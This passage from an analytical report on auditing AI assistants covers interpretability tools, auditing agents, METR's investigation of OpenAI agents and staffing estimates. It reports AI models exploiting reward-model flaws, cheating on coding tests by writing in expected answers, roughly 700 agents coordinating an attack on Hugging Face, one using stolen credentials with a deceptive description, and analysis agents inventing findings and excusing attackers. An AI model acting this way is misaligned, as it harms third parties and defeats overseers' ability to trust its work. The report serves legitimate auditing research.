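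The researchers gave this tool to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, one of the habits it was trained to have, and read descriptions of the target's activations. Some of these descriptions referred to the habit as a known bias of reward models, which was the root cause the agent had to find. Agents did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed without the target's training data. Earlier agents needed that data, which outside auditors of open-weight models seldom have.

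The tool also makes activations easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* notes that trained researchers must carefully interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and similar methods, whereas anyone can read a paragraph of English. A volunteer could therefore collect descriptions of what the assistant represents when it recommends headphones. Deciding whether to believe them still takes training, because they often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, especially when a theme recurs across neighbouring words.

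A good score for rebuilding activations doesn't show that the descriptions are true, which is another reason to treat each one as a hypothesis. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a version of the tool for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers started the tool's training with implausible statements, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

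The auditor also has to choose which layer of the network to examine. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target, its descriptions mentioned specific habits but not the root cause. The researchers have released trained versions for some popular open-weight models, but an auditor working on any other model would have to train a new one.

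Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring. In December 2026, Lindsey judged them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the company that develops them won't rely on them alone, an outside auditor shouldn't use them as the only evidence for an accusation.

### What is left for people

Agents are most useful for tasks whose results can be checked quickly. They can write the code for a probe, rerun 500 shopping questions on a new version of the model, sort the answers and draft a list of explanations. Nanda has seen his MATS fellows improve markedly within six months, partly because of better AI tools. This is one mentor's impression, and the tools' effect could be small or large, but it fits the results for the test-building agent.

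People still have to choose what to audit for. An agent can list a hundred ways an assistant might be biased, but a consumer organisation has to decide which ones would harm its members and how large a bias is worth reporting.

People are also still needed to spot false explanations. In AuditBench, one model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The auditing agent received summaries that described this directly, but it misread the behaviour as flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming-competition formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A good practitioner would probably have designed a better test.

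Finally, a person has to answer for the verdict. If the developer disputes the headphones report, its lawyers and engineers will want to question someone who understands each step. An auditor who can say only that the agent seemed confident will not be able to defend the verdict.

Agents therefore replace more of an engineer's work than of a research practitioner's. The four-person team costed earlier might not need its full-time engineer to audit modest-sized models. But this could make training harder, because many beginners learn what a normal result looks like by doing routine coding and testing. Employers should have trainees do some audits without agents, even if it takes longer.

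### Using a lab's model to audit a lab

The strongest agents run on models from the frontier labs, so an outside auditor may need one of a lab's own models to investigate that lab. METR used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened.

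METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how outside investigators depended on AI for their analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the actions and written reasoning of the agents under investigation, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They didn't examine activations, so this wasn't an interpretability audit. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model.

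METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. This is easy to believe, because many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged just one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, about what 40 full-time auditors work in a year.

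The agents' work was often poor. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever they were reading. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the agent that wrote this up didn't make the deception clear. A second agent, asked to review the case, wrote that the first agent might have been too harsh.

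METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The investigators checked what they could, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to defer to much of it. They noticed no lies, but METR says they could not rule out deliberate deception.

Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a post on his security blog, argues that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI supplied the premises, the data and the analysing model, and could redact the report. He points out that air-crash investigators don't work at the airline's desk, using the airline's software. He is right that using a participant in the incident as the analyst is a serious weakness, and METR's account of its limits largely supports him. But reading everything by hand wasn't realistic, and METR was open about the errors, so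 readers can discount its findings accordingly. It would have been better to repeat the most important analyses with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines if OpenAI objected to sending the transcripts elsewhere.

An auditor can depend on a lab even if the lab's model is honest. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in those six days. According to Ottenheimer, that is about the lowest yearly salary METR advertised for a cyberforensics investigator. OpenAI also had to switch off filters that were blocking the work, and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation without refusing anything.

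The headphones audit needs far less computing, so the consumer organisation has more choice of agents. It should use agents from two companies other than the assistant's developer, and remember that a competitor's model might be biased too. Agreement between the two agents is useful but not conclusive, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. An ordinary program, whose code a person has read, should do the final count of recommendations.

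The organisation can also test the agents during the audit. Suppose an auditor hides 30 answers with obvious steering among the transcripts. If an agent misses 10% of such answers, it has only about a 4% chance of finding all 30 (0.9³⁰). A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the agent reliably finds obvious cases. It would be weaker evidence that the agent finds subtle ones, and the test would offer little protection against an agent that recognised the planted answers.

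### Hours per audit, recalculated

The earlier estimate was 100 to 500 person-hours for one narrow question about one open-weight model. Agents could plausibly halve that. Suppose coding, running tests and sorting results take up 60% of the hours, and agents cut the human time for those tasks to a tenth. The total would then fall to 46% of the original (40% + 6%). Even if those tasks needed no human time, the other 40% would remain.

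The second assumption is that agents do everything except the review. The table allows 40 hours for a thorough review of one question, the same as for checking volunteers' work, and 20 hours for a simple review. It applies both assumptions to the earlier estimate of demand under a Massachusetts-style law, whose high case has four questions in every evaluation.

| | Without further savings | Agents halve the hours | Agents do all but review |
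|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per audit | 100–500 | 50–250 | 20–40 |
| Audits per full-time auditor a year | 3–16 | 6–32 | 40–80 |
| Full-time auditors needed, low case | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Full-time auditors needed, middle case | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0.6 |
| **Full-time auditors needed, high case** | **40** | **20** | **3.2** |

If agents halved the hours of work, the middle case would have about eight auditors available for fewer than four jobs. The high case would still need more than twice as many auditors as are likely to be available. If agents did everything except review, there would be enough auditors even in the high case, unless supply were also at its low estimate of one auditor.

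So far, the evidence supports the first assumption better than the second. A person reviewed an agent's work on five models in two hours, but those models weren't hiding anything. METR's experience suggests that review time can grow with the amount of material. Reading a thousand pages once, at three minutes a page, takes 50 hours, which is already more than the time allotted in the table. To save time, an organisation should limit the length of its agents' reports and require every claim to link to the raw evidence.

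AI agents will reduce the hours people spend on audits faster than the number of people needed. One reviewer may be enough for a routine check that finds nothing, but an accusation against a named company still needs a second person to try to refute it, however little time each spends.

### Why cheaper audits could need more people

At Transluce's pay rates, 500 hours of audit work cost about $160,000 and 40 hours cost about $13,000, excluding computing costs. Many organisations that would never consider paying $160,000 could afford $13,000. Those that already pay for audits would probably ask for more of them, since developers release new versions every few months and the same questions apply to each one.

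If each audit takes 40 hours instead of 500, total human work falls only if the number of audits grows by a factor of less than 12.5. The consumer organisation could easily exceed that. After auditing for headphones, it might want to check ten kinds of product on three assistants. Those 30 audits would take 1,200 hours, more than twice as long as the original one. If agents only halve the hours per audit, doubling the number of audits uses up the whole saving.

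Demand for white-box work in particular may rise as models' written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that only read transcripts will get less information from them, so their users will have more reason to pay somebody to examine activations. Legislators may also be more willing to require white-box audits once such audits cost less.

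False alarms would add to the work. Suppose agents check 1,000 combinations of model and question, with the same error rates as the human auditor in the earlier example and a real preference in one case out of a hundred. They would produce nine correct accusations and 99 false ones. Reviewing all 108 at 40 hours each would take 4,320 hours, or a year's work for 2.7 full-time auditors. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would leave about 19 accusations, less than half a year's work for one auditor. Adding clean models to tests like AuditBench would show which false-alarm rate is closer to the truth, and so how many people are needed to check the agents' findings.
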